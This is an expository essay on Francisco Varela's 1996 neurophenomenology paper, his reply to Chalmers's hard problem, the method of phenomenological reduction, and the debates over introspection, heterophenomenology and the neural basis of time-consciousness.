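# Varela's 1996 paper on neurophenomenology and its method of mutual constraints

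## The problem Varela set out to answer

Neurophenomenology is a research programme for studying consciousness. People trained to examine their own experience describe it while scientists measure their brain activity, and researchers use each account to test and correct the other. The programme in this form goes back to Francisco Varela's paper "Neurophenomenology: A Methodological Remedy for the Hard Problem", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 1996 (volume 3, number 4, pages 330–349). Varela (1946–2001) was a Chilean biologist, neuroscientist and philosopher who had helped develop autopoiesis, the theory that a living thing is a system that continually produces itself. In 1996 he was working at a neuroscience laboratory in the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. He had already argued, as co-author of *The Embodied Mind* (1991), that cognitive science needs a disciplined way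 of examining experience.

Charles Laughlin, John McManus and Eugene d'Aquili had used the word "neurophenomenology" in the subtitle of their 1990 book *Brain, Symbol and Experience*, but Varela gave it his own meaning. Phenomenology is the philosophical tradition, begun by Edmund Husserl, that describes experience as people live it. Varela called the prefix "neuro" a *nom de guerre*. He chose it in contrast to "neurophilosophy", which in his view treated Anglo-American philosophy of mind as the whole of philosophy, and he meant it to cover all the relevant findings of cognitive science, not only those about neurons.

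Varela's paper is a reply to David Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which the same journal had published in 1995. The first replies, including Max Velmans's *The Relation of Consciousness to the Material World* (1995), appeared alongside Chalmers's article, and more followed across several special issues. There were 26 in all, from philosophers, neuroscientists, psychologists and physicists, and Chalmers answered them in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997). Later that year MIT Press published the whole exchange, including Varela's paper, in Jonathan Shear's book *Explaining Consciousness* (1997).

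### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers divides the problem of consciousness in two. The problems he calls easy concern abilities of people and animals, such as telling stimuli apart, bringing information together, reporting their own mental states, directing attention, controlling behaviour, and waking and sleeping. Scientists explain an ability of this kind by finding a mechanism that performs it. Chalmers thought the details would probably take a century or two of difficult work, but he saw no obstacle in principle. He compares this to genetics, where a gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on. Once biologists had shown how DNA does this, nothing further about genes remained to explain.

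Experience does not fit the model. Chalmers describes it with a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, saying there is "something it is like" to see red or hear a clarinet. Even if neuroscientists had explained all the abilities listed above, it would still make sense to ask why experience accompanies them. This is the hard problem. Chalmers defends the question by comparing it with a complaint about genes. Someone who accepts an explanation of how DNA transmits hereditary information, but objects that it doesn't show how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Someone who accepts an explanation of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still ask why anyone experiences that information without making a similar mistake. Chalmers uses Joseph Levine's term "explanatory gap" for the gap between descriptions of these functions and descriptions of experience.

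He then applies the test to theories of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 cycles per second are the basis of consciousness. When groups of neurons that represent the colour and the shape of one object oscillate in step, the brain can treat the two as belonging together. Chalmers allows that this may explain how the brain binds and stores information, but it does not explain why binding and storage should come with experience. Bernard Baars had proposed a "global workspace", a sort of blackboard where specialised unconscious processes share information. That may explain why some information is available throughout the mind, but it does not explain why availability should feel like anything.

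Chalmers thinks proposals that appeal to chaos theory, nonalgorithmic processes or quantum mechanics fare no better. Each adds another physical process, and one can still ask why that process should give rise to experience, as one could with the oscillations. He argues that any physical account describes structure and dynamics, from which only more structure and dynamics follow. He adds that, for any physical process, it is coherent to suppose that it occurs without experience, so no description of the process can entail that experience is there.

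Chalmers concludes that an explanation of experience needs an "extra ingredient". He proposes a non-reductive theory, which does not explain experience wholly in terms of something simpler. He cites a precedent from nineteenth-century physics, when Maxwell and others could not derive electromagnetism from mechanics and so treated charge and electromagnetic forces as basic. Chalmers would treat experience as basic too, alongside mass and space-time, and look for laws that state which physical processes go with which experiences. Such a theory would not explain why experience exists, just as physics does not explain why matter exists.

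The argument depends on its first step, the claim that explaining the functions leaves experience unexplained, and some of the other commentators rejected it. Daniel Dennett holds that once the functions are explained, nothing is left to explain. Chalmers replied that so counterintuitive a view needs a strong argument and that Dennett had hardly offered one, though he admitted that his own arguments assume a notion of consciousness distinct from any function. Other materialists accept that the question is real and hope to answer it by identifying experience with some physical property, an identity they regard as a discovery, not a definition. Chalmers had already said in the 1995 article that such an identity would not close the explanatory gap. Varela does not join this debate. He accepts the first step but disagrees with Chalmers about what to do next.

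Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, later restated the problem in terms of data. When someone listens to music, an observer can record the sound, its effects on her ear and auditory cortex, her movements and her words. These are third-person data. Her reports of how the music sounds and feels to her are first-person data. A science of music that explained all the third-person data but left out the experience would be, in Chalmers's words, "a seriously incomplete science of music". Her words are both behaviour that a microphone can record and evidence of what she is experiencing, and it matters a good deal how reliable they are as evidence.

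Varela's paper is in effect a long argument against a claim Chalmers made in 1995. Chalmers granted that nobody can observe another person's experience directly, but thought that one's own case and other people's reports provide "more than enough data to get a theory off the ground".

### Varela's map of the debate

Consciousness had been, as Varela puts it, "an impolite topic even within cognitive science", but by the mid-1990s many books were being published about it. He connects the hard problem with the field's success in explaining vision, movement and memory by mechanisms in which experience plays no part, which made consciousness seem to do nothing. Meanwhile, brain imaging let researchers study mental imagery and emotion directly, so they had to ask whether they could take subjects' reports at face value.

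Varela arranges the main authors around four points, like those of a compass. He includes only positions with a working link to current science. He leaves out both traditional dualists, such as the physiologist John Eccles, and the quantum theorists, whose views he calls "extreme and unnecessary".

On the far right he puts neuro-reductionism, with the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Crick and Koch. Crick had told his readers that they were "nothing but a pack of neurons". Varela objects that this approach deals with the hard problem by eliminating experience and putting a neurobiological account in its place. He is harsher here than Chalmers, who did not think Crick and Koch were really claiming to solve the hard problem, and who quoted Koch's advice to forget about subjective feelings for the time being and study something easier.

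Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness. Varela lists Baars, Dennett, the linguist Ray Jackendoff, William Calvin and Gerald Edelman as functionalists. He thinks they all take much the same approach. They start with separate cognitive capacities, build a theory that fits them together, and offer the resulting unity as an account of experience. The step from that unity to experience stays vague, because nearly all the data, and all the checks on the theory, come from outside the experiencing person.

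Varela gives the most space to Dennett, who had dismissed phenomenology in about 15 lines of a 550-page book, *Consciousness Explained* (1991), because it never found a method everyone could agree on. Varela answers that nobody demands universal agreement about Darwinism before treating it as a useful research programme. That is a fair reply to a demand for universal agreement, but Dennett could still ask for some way for two careful observers to settle a disagreement about what an experience is like. Varela needs a method that provides one, since the comparison with Darwinism does not.

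The "mysterians", Nagel and Colin McGinn, are at the bottom of the map. They argue that the hard problem is unsolvable because of limits on how we come to know about the mental. Varela says little against them beyond calling their position a "pessimistic surrender".

Varela places himself on the left side, with others who treat experience as irreducible and give first-person accounts a central role. He admits that they are an odd group: John Searle, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, Gordon Globus, and, at the edge, Owen Flanagan and Chalmers. He does not claim that the scheme is very precise, and he soon changed it. *Consciousness and Cognitive Sciences* (2022), which he wrote in his last years and which went online long after his death, has only three positions. It omits the mysterians, no longer lists Chalmers among the allies, and places Baars both with the functionalists and on Varela's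 own side.

Varela's most important criticism for the rest of the paper is of two authors with different positions. Searle is the closer ally. He had written that the mental has "an irreducibly first-person ontology", meaning that experiences exist only as somebody's experiences, and Varela quotes him with approval. Searle then argues that nobody can observe subjectivity, because the observer and the thing observed are the same, and to introspect a conscious state is just to be in that state. So the irreducibility of consciousness, on his account, "has no deep consequences". Varela finds this an odd place to stop, because the conclusion is sound but leaves researchers with nothing to do. Searle also does not keep to this position, since a chapter of the same book sets out twelve basic features of consciousness. Varela asks how Searle found these features if not by introspection, how he checked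 them, and why he listed these twelve and not others.

Jackendoff approaches the problem as a functionalist. He locates all causes in the "computational mind", treats experience as a projection from it, and concludes that consciousness "is not good for anything". Yet he also says that what people notice about their experience should constrain theories of computation, which is close to what Varela wants. When people disagree about what they notice, though, Jackendoff offers only the hope that they will settle the matter "in an atmosphere of mutual trust". Varela objects ("Mutual trust indeed!") and wants a strict method instead.

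### What Varela grants and what he refuses

Varela agrees with Chalmers on more points than the tone of his paper might suggest. He accepts that experience is irreducible and that any explanation of it must be non-reductive. He also accepts that science cannot discard experience as biology discarded the vital spirit, which was posited to explain other things, because experience is itself what needs explaining.

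Varela rejects the extra ingredient that Chalmers thinks is needed to explain consciousness. He says Chalmers assumes from the outset that only a new theoretical principle can bridge the gap between physical processes and experience, and he denies that any "theoretical fix" will do so. Chalmers ends up proposing a theory in which information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. Varela is scathing about this theory, and says he is "dumbfounded" that a book as acute as *The Conscious Mind* (1996) falls back on an old cybernetic idea. He thinks the obstacle is practical ignorance, because Western science has hardly any tradition of training people to examine experience, and he blames this lack for how opaque consciousness seems.

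Varela's argument is more a diagnosis than a proof, since it does not show that no theoretical principle could ever work. He also somewhat overstates his distance from Chalmers. The laws Chalmers seeks would connect experience with physical processes, and finding them would require good descriptions of experience. The two disagree mainly about whether science currently lacks a theory, as Chalmers thinks, or skill in describing experience, as Varela thinks.

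Varela also replaces Chalmers's question of why physical processes give rise to experience with a search for "meaningful bridges between two irreducible phenomenal domains". He is open about the change, and compares it to other cases in which scientists got past a problem by recasting it. It might still be an example of what Chalmers had complained about, papers that open with the mystery of experience and close with a theory of something easier. A researcher could build many such bridges and still not know why there is experience at all.

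At the end of the paper he sets out his argument in four steps:

1. Lived experience is a field of phenomena in its own right, irreducible to anything else, and no theoretical addition will bridge the gap between it and the physical world.
2. The field therefore needs a rigorous method of exploration, together with practical know-how for carrying it out.
3. Phenomenology provides the style of inquiry, and a growing community of researchers has to take it up.
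4. That community should look for mutual constraints between what the examination of experience reveals and what the cognitive sciences establish.

Varela predicts that without such a change, the problem will keep coming back, and people will go on either explaining experience away or declaring the problem too hard to solve.

Varela also uses "hard" in two new senses, both practical, whereas Chalmers meant a difficulty of principle. It takes hard work to train and stabilise the skill of examining experience, much as it does to learn an instrument or a new language, and it is hard to change the habits of science. Varela wanted every student of cognitive science who works on experience to master the skill, and he wanted journals to change their refereeing standards and editorial policies so that the effort would count in a young researcher's career. He conceded that this is anathema to the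 tradition of objectivist science.

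## How experience is to be examined

Varela took the outline of his method from Husserl, though he says his version belongs to no particular school. He calls it his own synthesis of phenomenology, modern cognitive science and other traditions that study experience.

### What Varela takes from Husserl

In ordinary life, people take for granted that the world is there, that they are persons within it, and that they already know what seeing or remembering is like. Husserl called this the "natural attitude". Someone who reaches for a cup sees a solid, round object and seldom notices that only one side of it appears to her, or that its rim looks oval from where she sits.

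Phenomenologists suspend assumptions such as the belief that a cup is round. They set the belief aside for a while, without denying it, and attend to how the cup appears. Husserl's slogan "Back to the things themselves!" refers to things as people experience them, before any theory about them. Varela borrows a comparison from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that science is related to the experienced world as geography is to a forest or river we already knew.

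Husserl also hoped that a science of experience would provide the foundation for the natural sciences, since all knowledge begins in somebody's experience. Varela repeats this hope but mostly uses Husserl's technique. The philosopher Christian Coseru, in *From Phenomenology to First-person Phenomena and Back*, thinks this reading of Husserl is narrow. Husserl was asking what makes it possible for anything to appear to anyone, and on Coseru's account Varela turned that question into a way of gathering reports for scientists to use. The criticism is fair as history, and it also matters in the laboratory, because researchers who skip Husserl's question may start with an unexamined idea of what counts as an experience.

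### The four aspects of the reduction

Varela proposes to examine experience through phenomenological reduction. He warns that "reduction" here means the opposite of reducing mind to brain. He divides the method into four intertwined aspects: attitude, intuition, invariants and training. An exercise can illustrate all four, in which a listener strikes a piano key, lets the note die away, and tries to describe what it is like to hear it end.

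**Attitude.** The listener begins with many beliefs about what is happening, for example that the string is losing energy, that the note is an A, and that the sound is there at one moment and gone the next. She suspends these beliefs, an act Varela compares to a sudden, passing doubt. She cannot stop thoughts from coming, and Varela says it is a common mistake to try. She notices each thought ("it must have stopped by now"), lets it go, and turns her attention back to where the thought came from.

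**Intuition.** With fewer beliefs in the way, the ending should seem closer and more vivid. She may find that it has no sharp edge, and that for a second or so she cannot tell whether she still hears the note. Then she imagines variations, such as cutting the note off abruptly, replacing it with a voice, or putting it in the middle of a melody, and looks for what must remain for her to still experience something ending. In every variation, she seems to remain aware of the note as just past when the silence comes. Without that awareness, which Husserl called retention, she would experience silence but no ending.

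Varela describes the moment of insight as an "Aha!" that carries conviction, and he treats this conviction as the evidence on which phenomenology rests. He compares it to being convinced by a mathematical proof. The comparison is somewhat generous to phenomenology, because a convinced mathematician and other people can recheck the proof line by line, while someone examining her own experience has only her conviction until she describes what she found.

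**Invariants.** The listener puts what she notices into words, a sketch or a formula that other people can test on their own experience, such as "hearing a note end includes an awareness of the note as just past". Varela calls such public descriptions invariants because people reach them through variations. He adds that a description also shapes the experience it records. Once the listener has learned the phrase "just past", she will probably hear the next note with it in mind. Varela accepts this as part of the method, but it makes agreement between listeners weaker evidence, because two listeners who learned the same phrase from the same teacher may agree because of the phrase.

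Chalmers added in his 1997 reply to his commentators that a further difficulty is the lack of a formal language for describing experience. Most words for experience derive from words for things in the outside world. He expected structural features, such as the geometry of the visual field, to be the easiest to formalise, and the rest to cause special problems. The piano example supports this, because "just past" describes a structure in time that could equally apply to a flash of light, but does not describe how the note sounded. Varela's best examples are also structural, so his method can make progress without solving this problem, but only on part of what Chalmers wants explained.

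The attitude of suspension is fragile, and people need long practice to hold it steady and to describe well what they find. On a first attempt, the listener will probably drift into thinking about the piano, or about whether she is doing the exercise correctly. Varela thought this need for training might be the greatest obstacle to his programme, because a whole community of researchers would have to commit to the practice. He compared the lack of such training to a world where people could move rhythmically but nobody had ever taught dance.

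### The Buddhist source

Varela already had a model of such training. In *The Embodied Mind*, he, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch had argued that cognitive science contains a circle, because the people who study the mind have experiences themselves and their findings apply to them too. The three concluded that scientists cannot step outside this circle and should cultivate it. To learn how, they turned to Buddhism, where practitioners of mindfulness learn over years to keep their attention on what is happening in their minds. Varela says the book used Asian traditions as a "distant mirror" of what Western science needed to develop for itself.

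The 1996 paper concentrates more on method than *The Embodied Mind* did. It breaks the examination of experience into parts that a researcher could learn, and it gives the results a definite role in testing scientific accounts. It also treats phenomenology more favourably. The book had portrayed Husserl's project as a failure, a judgement that Thompson withdrew in the preface to the 2016 second edition, according to Coseru.

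Buddhism supplied practical instruction that Husserl's followers had mostly neglected, but also doctrines about what a practitioner will find. Coseru warns that contemplatives' reports may reflect those doctrines. A meditator who reports finding no lasting self, after being taught that there is none, may have discovered something or may have learned what to say. Bracketing is supposed to remove such expectations, but nobody can tell from the report alone whether it did.

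### Putting the method into practice

Varela admitted that his readers could get no more than a "passing whiff" of the reduction from his paper, and promised a fuller account with the philosopher Natalie Depraz and the psychologist Pierre Vermersch. Antoine Lutz and Thompson (2003), in *Neurophenomenology*, set out the procedure that came of this work as a cycle with three phases:

1. In suspension, the subject sets aside beliefs and habitual thoughts about the experience.
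2. In redirection, she turns her attention from the object to the process of experiencing it. The pianist would turn from the note to her hearing of it.
3. In receptivity, she stops searching and lets features of the experience emerge.

The subject describes the experience afterwards. Subjects rarely notice distinctions immediately, so they repeat the same task many times and observe how one occasion differs from another. Repetition serves much of the purpose that Varela gave to imagined variation, and it suits a laboratory better because an experimenter can record each occasion.

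Subjects who know the cycle can carry it out alone. For others, an interviewer can supply some of the discipline, using techniques known in the literature as second-person methods. In *Neurophenomenology revisited*, Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015) describe several of these methods, two of which are the most relevant here.

Vermersch began developing the elicitation interview in the late 1970s to find out how people solve problems. The interviewer asks the person to recall one particular occasion, and guides her back to its sights, sounds and bodily feelings until she seems almost to relive it. Signs of this include slower speech, pauses and looking away from the interviewer's face. The interviewer then asks her to describe the experience in order ("What happens after this?") and to give more detail about each moment. The questions must not suggest an answer. The interviewer asks how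 she did something, never why, because "why" invites justifications.

Russell Hurlburt's descriptive experience sampling relies less on memory. A beeper sounds at random five or six times a day, and the participant notes what she was experiencing just before the beep. An interviewer goes through the notes with her about a day later, and she gets better at describing her experience over several rounds. Hurlburt asks only about what she was already aware of at the beep, whereas Vermersch also asks about features she lived through without noticing. His elicitation interview can therefore reveal more, but it also carries a greater risk of suggestion.

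### Laboratories that could not agree

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the psychologists Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener and the Würzburg school in Germany all used trained self-observation, but their laboratories could not agree on whether people need mental images to solve problems. Varela blames their instructions. Experimenters told observers what to look for and which distinctions to make, so the reports drifted towards each laboratory's theory, and the dispute turned into arguments about authority. He says bracketing does the opposite, because observers suspend their ideas about what they ought to find.

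Neurophenomenology and introspection do differ in procedure, at least in the later work. Olivares and colleagues describe a form of introspection in which the researcher trains subjects to leave out interpretation but gives them the categories in advance. Neurophenomenologists ask open questions and let subjects find their own categories, as in a 2002 experiment by Lutz, Varela and others. This removes one cause of the old deadlock, but it gives two laboratories no way to proceed if their subjects still disagree after careful bracketing. Varela also points to phenomenology's uninterrupted history, but a tradition can last a long time without settling its disputes.

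The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that nobody can settle disagreements between introspective reports. If one person calls a colour the purest blue anyone can see and another finds a hint of green in it, no procedure will show who is right. Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, replies that phenomenologists do not make claims of that sort. Husserl's *Logical Investigations* analyses meaning, pictures, and the relation of parts to wholes, and his successors revised these analyses without claiming to have introspected better. This defends Husserl well but helps Varela less, because he needs individuals to report on particular moments of their own experience. If two people give different reports, one may have made a mistake, or they may have had different experiences.

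### Whether training distorts experience

In a 1993 review of *The Embodied Mind*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that people who learn to observe their experience transform the everyday experience they set out to study. Chalmers raised a similar worry in 1997, that attending to an experience changes it. He thought this would do little harm while descriptions were coarse, but that it might eventually lead to "deep paradoxes of observership".

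Varela agrees that training changes experience. In his view the reduction brings new experiences into being, and he never claimed that it uncovers a deeper layer that was already there. He also denies that there is any standard of normal or real experience for training to distort. Lutz and Thompson call the change "not a limitation, but an advantage", and compare it to learning to taste wine or speak a second language.

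The reply answers the charge that trained observers falsify an original experience, but it raises the question of whether their reports describe anyone else's. An expert taster can say what she finds in a wine, but her report doesn't show whether a novice tastes the same things without noticing them or doesn't taste them at all. Lutz and Thompson acknowledge that it "remains open" whether data from trained subjects hold for other people, and they consider this less urgent than getting new data. That priority is reasonable for a young field, as long as nobody presents the findings as facts about human consciousness in general.

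Varela believes that everyone's experience follows some basic structural principles, much as physical objects conform to geometry, and he expects the list of these invariants to converge. Yet he also tells Dreyfus that experience is open-ended and pliable. Both claims can be true if training changes what people experience but not the structure of their experience. Varela gives no evidence that training has this effect.

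### Whether people know their own minds

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers had secretly manipulated a cause of people's behaviour and then asked them to explain it. Most did not mention the manipulated cause. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they base their explanations on implicit theories about what usually causes what.

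Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) tested the point with a card trick in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They showed 80 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed back the chosen photograph, or on some trials the other one, and asked for reasons. Participants detected only about 27% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made.

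Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the trick with 30 students who had no training in describing experience. Each session was to include three swaps, but the experimenter ended it early if the student noticed one at once. For one of the three swaps, the experimenter left the card face down and conducted an elicitation interview of 17 to 45 minutes before the student turned the card over. Students detected the swap in 80% of trials with an interview (20 of 25) and 33% of trials without one (16 of 48). These figures include students who recognised the swap only when the experimenter asked about it or revealed it at the end. Immediate detection was also more common with an interview (8 of 25 trials) than without one (5 of 48).

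This is the best evidence in the debate that an interviewer can help an untrained person recover something she would otherwise miss. But the two conditions differed in more than the style of questioning. In the unguided trials, students gave their reasons while looking at the wrong face, whereas guided students spent up to 45 minutes recalling the right one before they saw the substitute. A different kind of long conversation about the photographs might have helped as well, but the experiment did not test this. The interviewer also knew which cards were false, though Petitmengin and colleagues answer that their transcripts contain no hints about the faces.

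Detecting a swap also shows only that a student remembers which face she chose. She may still be wrong about why she chose it, and Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was about causes. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, offer a better defence. They grant that an individual's report may be flawed if researchers take it as a complete and objective account of the processes behind her behaviour, and they think the dispute depends on what people expect from introspection. The reduction fits a modest expectation, since the subject describes how an experience appears and sets its causes aside. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence does not refute such a method, though it does count against any neurophenomenologist who accepts a subject's explanation of her own behaviour.

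People can also be wrong about how things appear to them. Chalmers listed this as a difficulty in 1997 but did not find it fatal, because scientists make progress even though judgements about the outside world can be wrong. He asked only that judgements about experience be mostly accurate when people attend carefully. But scientists correct mistakes about the outside world by having someone else look, and nobody else can look at a person's experience.

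In 2011 Tom Froese, Cassandra Gould and Anil Seth proposed a way round this, which Olivares and colleagues describe. Subjects briefly see a crowded display. They typically say they saw all of it but can report only about four items. An interviewer who has not seen the display then helps them recall more, and the number of extra items gives a score for the interviewer's skill or the subject's. Readers could use these scores to judge how far to trust other reports from the same people. Hurlburt replied that his own method could not be validated in this way, and Petitmengin and Bitbol had reservations about judging descriptions of experience by outside performance. As of 2015 nobody had run the test. Someone might recall displays well and still describe pain badly, but in this test, at least, another person knows the right answer.

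### Dennett's alternative

Dennett thinks researchers can avoid the problem by never assuming that a report is true. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) calls his method heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of another person. The researcher records what the subject says, interprets it, and lists what the subject believes about her experience. These beliefs are the data, and a theory of consciousness has to explain why she holds them. In Dennett's comic example, a subject warns that the building is on fire, and the researcher notes that she believes the building is on fire. Dennett compares this suspension of judgment to Husserl's bracketing, applied to another person's claims.

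Critics say that the data should be the experiences, not people's beliefs about them. Dennett replies that if people have experiences they do not believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to the scientist. If they believe in experiences they do not have, researchers need to explain the belief. He concludes that researchers lose nothing in either case by using beliefs as their data.

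The first half of the dilemma assumes that people's access to their experience is fixed. Lutz and Thompson hold that training can make people aware of features that they had lived through without noticing. If so, people may be able to report after a month of practice what they cannot access today. Dennett could answer that the practice produced the new feature, which would raise the question about trained and untrained subjects again.

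Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, also objects to the way Dennett checks reports. In well-known experiments, people said they compared two drawings by rotating one in the mind's eye. Dennett holds that if the brain processes no images, such reports are fictions of a sort. Thompson replies that people are describing what visualising is like for them, not making a claim about the format in which the brain stores information. He is right about what the reports mean. Zahavi adds that Dennett is less neutral than he says, because he denies that there is any "seeming" beyond the belief that something seems so.

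A scientist can reject that denial and still hold that a report is not proof of its own accuracy. Lutz and Thompson do so, saying that subjects are fallible and that the experimenter can remain critical. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans defends a middle position, which Chalmers also prefers, that researchers should accept a report as a guide to the person's experience unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged both to name an experiment that this position allows and his own forbids. Chalmers conceded that the two positions allow the same experiments and differ in their interpretation of the results.

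Thompson says his method and Dennett's would not differ substantively if Dennett encouraged subjects to train, treated their descriptions as expressions of experience unless there was good reason not to, and stopped judging those descriptions by the format of brain processes. Until then, he considers heterophenomenology "methodologically incomplete". The complaint is justified at least on training, because Dennett explains how to treat a report but says very little about how to get a better one.

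## How the two accounts are meant to constrain each other

Varela's working hypothesis is that a description of how experience is structured and the corresponding account from cognitive science place "reciprocal constraints" on each other. Neither account ranks above the other. Varela hoped that together they would give a "stereoscopic" view.

### The two directions

Varela thought it was easy to see how science could illuminate experience, and he spends little time on it. Suppose a woman reports that her attention was steady for a minute, but recordings show two quite different patterns of brain activity in that time. If an interviewer took her back over that minute, she might realise that she had forced herself to concentrate at first and become absorbed later. The recordings would not prove her first description wrong, since two patterns could accompany one experience, but she could use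 them to decide which moments to re-examine. Lutz and Thompson have this sort of correction in mind when they say that brain data should lead subjects to revise their descriptions and help them notice what they could not notice before. In 2003 they still wrote that such data "might eventually" do this, and they cited one preliminary example, a study of epileptic seizures.

Varela thought researchers ignored one direction of influence, from experience to science. One of his examples is attention. Researchers had used brain imaging to distinguish three networks, for orienting to a stimulus, calling up patterns from memory and staying alert. Varela asked how anyone could connect such networks with consciousness without finding out what kinds of attention people experience. If trained subjects consistently described five kinds, the three networks might still be real, but a theory based on them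 would not account for the experience of attention.

Varela wants descriptions of experience to be "an integral element of the validation" of a theory about the brain. Many scientists would accept such descriptions as a source of ideas, but he thinks this "heuristic" use is too little. Someone who proposes that neural synchrony integrates activity across the brain would have to show that the idea fits the recordings and helps explain how people describe, for example, the duration of an experience.

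Lutz and Thompson are more cautious than Varela. They write of "strong constraints", but they also call first-person data a "heuristic" for describing and measuring brain processes, a word Varela had found too weak. A researcher can use a heuristic to find a pattern in her recordings, but she then judges whether the pattern is real from the recordings alone. Under Varela's rule, a poor fit with experience would count against her proposal even if the recordings supported it.

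Varela limits the rule to accounts that bear directly on experience, which excludes topics such as cellular responses and the diffusion of neurotransmitters. This is sensible, because nobody can tell from experience how a chemical spreads between neurons. But he gives no test for which accounts are exempt, and one of his own examples, perceptual filling-in, draws on studies of single cells. A neuroscientist whose theory conflicts with people's descriptions of their experience could reply that the theory concerns a level the rule does not cover.

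### The experience of the present

Varela's main example is the experience of time. Physicists represent time as a line of points, on which the present has no length. Husserl argued that nobody experiences it that way. A listener has the retention that the piano exercise showed, and also anticipates what comes next, which Husserl called protention.

Varela pairs this description with evidence that the neural activity behind a cognitive event needs a minimum time to form. Varela and Thompson explain why in *Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind*. Seeing, remembering, feeling and moving involve areas scattered across the brain. Groups of neurons in these areas oscillate at between 6 and 80 cycles per second, and distant groups can synchronise into an assembly for a fraction of a second before it breaks up and another forms. In one experiment, long-distance synchrony rose about a quarter of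 a second after people saw a picture they recognised as a face, collapsed at around half a second, and rose again as they pressed a button. Varela and Thompson suggest that the collapse may separate one moment of experience from the next.

If Varela is right to connect Husserl's description of the experienced present with synchrony in neural assemblies, that description limits what a neuroscientist can propose. It counts against any theory in which the brain produces a series of separate snapshots, because such a theory might explain why one experience follows another but not why people experience one thing as following another. It would also count against synchrony as the mechanism if assemblies lasted only a hundredth of a second, which seems too short for a present that includes the just-past.

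The neural evidence could in turn challenge Husserl's description of time-consciousness as a continuous flow. If the brain keeps building and dismantling neural assemblies, people who examine their experience have a reason to look for breaks in it. If they found some, phenomenologists would have to revise Husserl's account. If they found none, Varela and Thompson could give up the idea that an assembly's collapse divides moments, or insist that the breaks exist but nobody notices them. The working hypothesis does not settle which they should do. Shaun Gallagher, in *The past, present and future of time-consciousness*, argues that Varela's account calls for a closer look at the phenomenology.

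In 1999 Varela tried to explain retention itself. He suggested that assemblies of neurons that stay in step for about a second are the neural correlates of the experienced present, and that retention is a "dynamical trajectory". The position and speed of a ball rolling in a bowl depend on where it started, although the ball contains no record of its path. Varela thought that the brain's present state likewise reflects its recent past without representing it. Barry Dainton sets out the proposal and its critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*.

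Dan Lloyd objects that this shows only how the real past affects the present, whereas retention is the *apparent* past, the previous moment as it still seems to the listener. Rick Grush adds that if Varela were right, "every physical system in the universe would exhibit Husserlian retention", including the ball. More generally, Grush argues that a brain process need not have the same timing as the experience it produces, so a brain state can bear traces of the past without producing an experience that does. Dainton agrees, and points out that the experience of change may itself stretch over time, in which case no single moment has to contain the past. Vargas, Canales-Johnson and Fuentes, in *Neurofenomenología del tiempo según Francisco Varela*, similarly object that Varela matches neural integration with clock time and not with time as people live it.

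These objections seriously weaken Varela's case because he developed this example further than any other. He shows that a neural assembly takes time to form and that the experienced present has some duration, but he does not show that either fact explains the other.

Grush's own model is a possible example of a tighter constraint. When an experimenter delivers five quick taps at the wrist, five further up the arm and five at the elbow, people feel a single series of evenly spaced taps travelling up the arm. They feel the second tap some way above the wrist, although the brain has no signal yet that later taps will land higher up. Grush proposes that the brain estimates a whole stretch of events, reaching about a tenth of a second into the past and the future, and revises the earlier part as new signals arrive. If so, retention is not a faithful copy of what someone experienced a moment ago,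 and phenomenologists would have to describe it differently. A person's report cannot fully test this idea, because she would say the same thing whether she never felt the second tap at her wrist or felt it there and forgot. Dainton also warns that Grush still has to show that experience shares the structure of the brain's estimates.

### Perceptual filling-in

In some drawings, people see an edge running across a gap where the paper is blank. Dennett thinks the brain merely judges that there is an edge, and that consciousness is "all tell and no show". Varela replies that phenomenologists had long distinguished how a thing looks from what a person judges it to be, and that neural data seem to support the distinction. The phenomenological description would then rule out a theory that allows only for judgements. Conversely, if neuroscientists found no activity corresponding to the edge, people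 might have to ask whether they see it or only judge that it is there.

This example is clearer than the one about time, but it fits poorly with Thompson's reply to Dennett that reports of visualising make no claim about the brain's storage format. If the storage format cannot refute a report about visualising, neurophenomenologists need to explain why it can support a report about seeing an edge.

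### More than correlation?

Varela contrasts his hypothesis with a common form of reasoning known as a linking proposition:

Φ looks like Ψ ⇒ Φ explains Ψ

Here Φ stands for something neural and Ψ for something in experience. Varela's example is binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees first one and then the other. David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis had found neurons in monkeys whose activity changed when the animals' perception switched, and Crick treated this as an explanation of that kind of visual consciousness. Varela objects that this does not explain how the neurons relate to the rest of the brain's activity, how they acquire their meaning, or what turns their activity into an experience.

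A theory of large-scale synchrony could help explain the neurons' relation to the rest of the brain, and perhaps their meaning. It does not explain why there is any experience, and Chalmers made the same objection to Crick and Koch's theory of oscillations. Varela's account of time is also close to being a linking proposition. He notes that forming a neural assembly and the experienced present both take time, and concludes that synchrony "illuminates" the present. His method differs from Crick's reasoning mainly in its procedure, which requires researchers to examine the experience carefully before they compare it with anything, and to be ready to change either account when the two do not fit.

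Varela asks whether his view is just a new version of identity theory, which holds that an experience is a brain process. "Not really", he answers, because researchers would establish the correspondences by examining experience rather than assume them for philosophical reasons. But an identity theorist could use the same method and then argue that identity best explains the results. Kirchhoff and Hutto (2016), in *Never Mind the Gap*, argue that neurophenomenologists have to accept a strict identity to deal with the hard problem. Varela and Thompson prefer to treat mental and physical properties as two irreducible aspects of a single thing, the living animal, which the method also allows.

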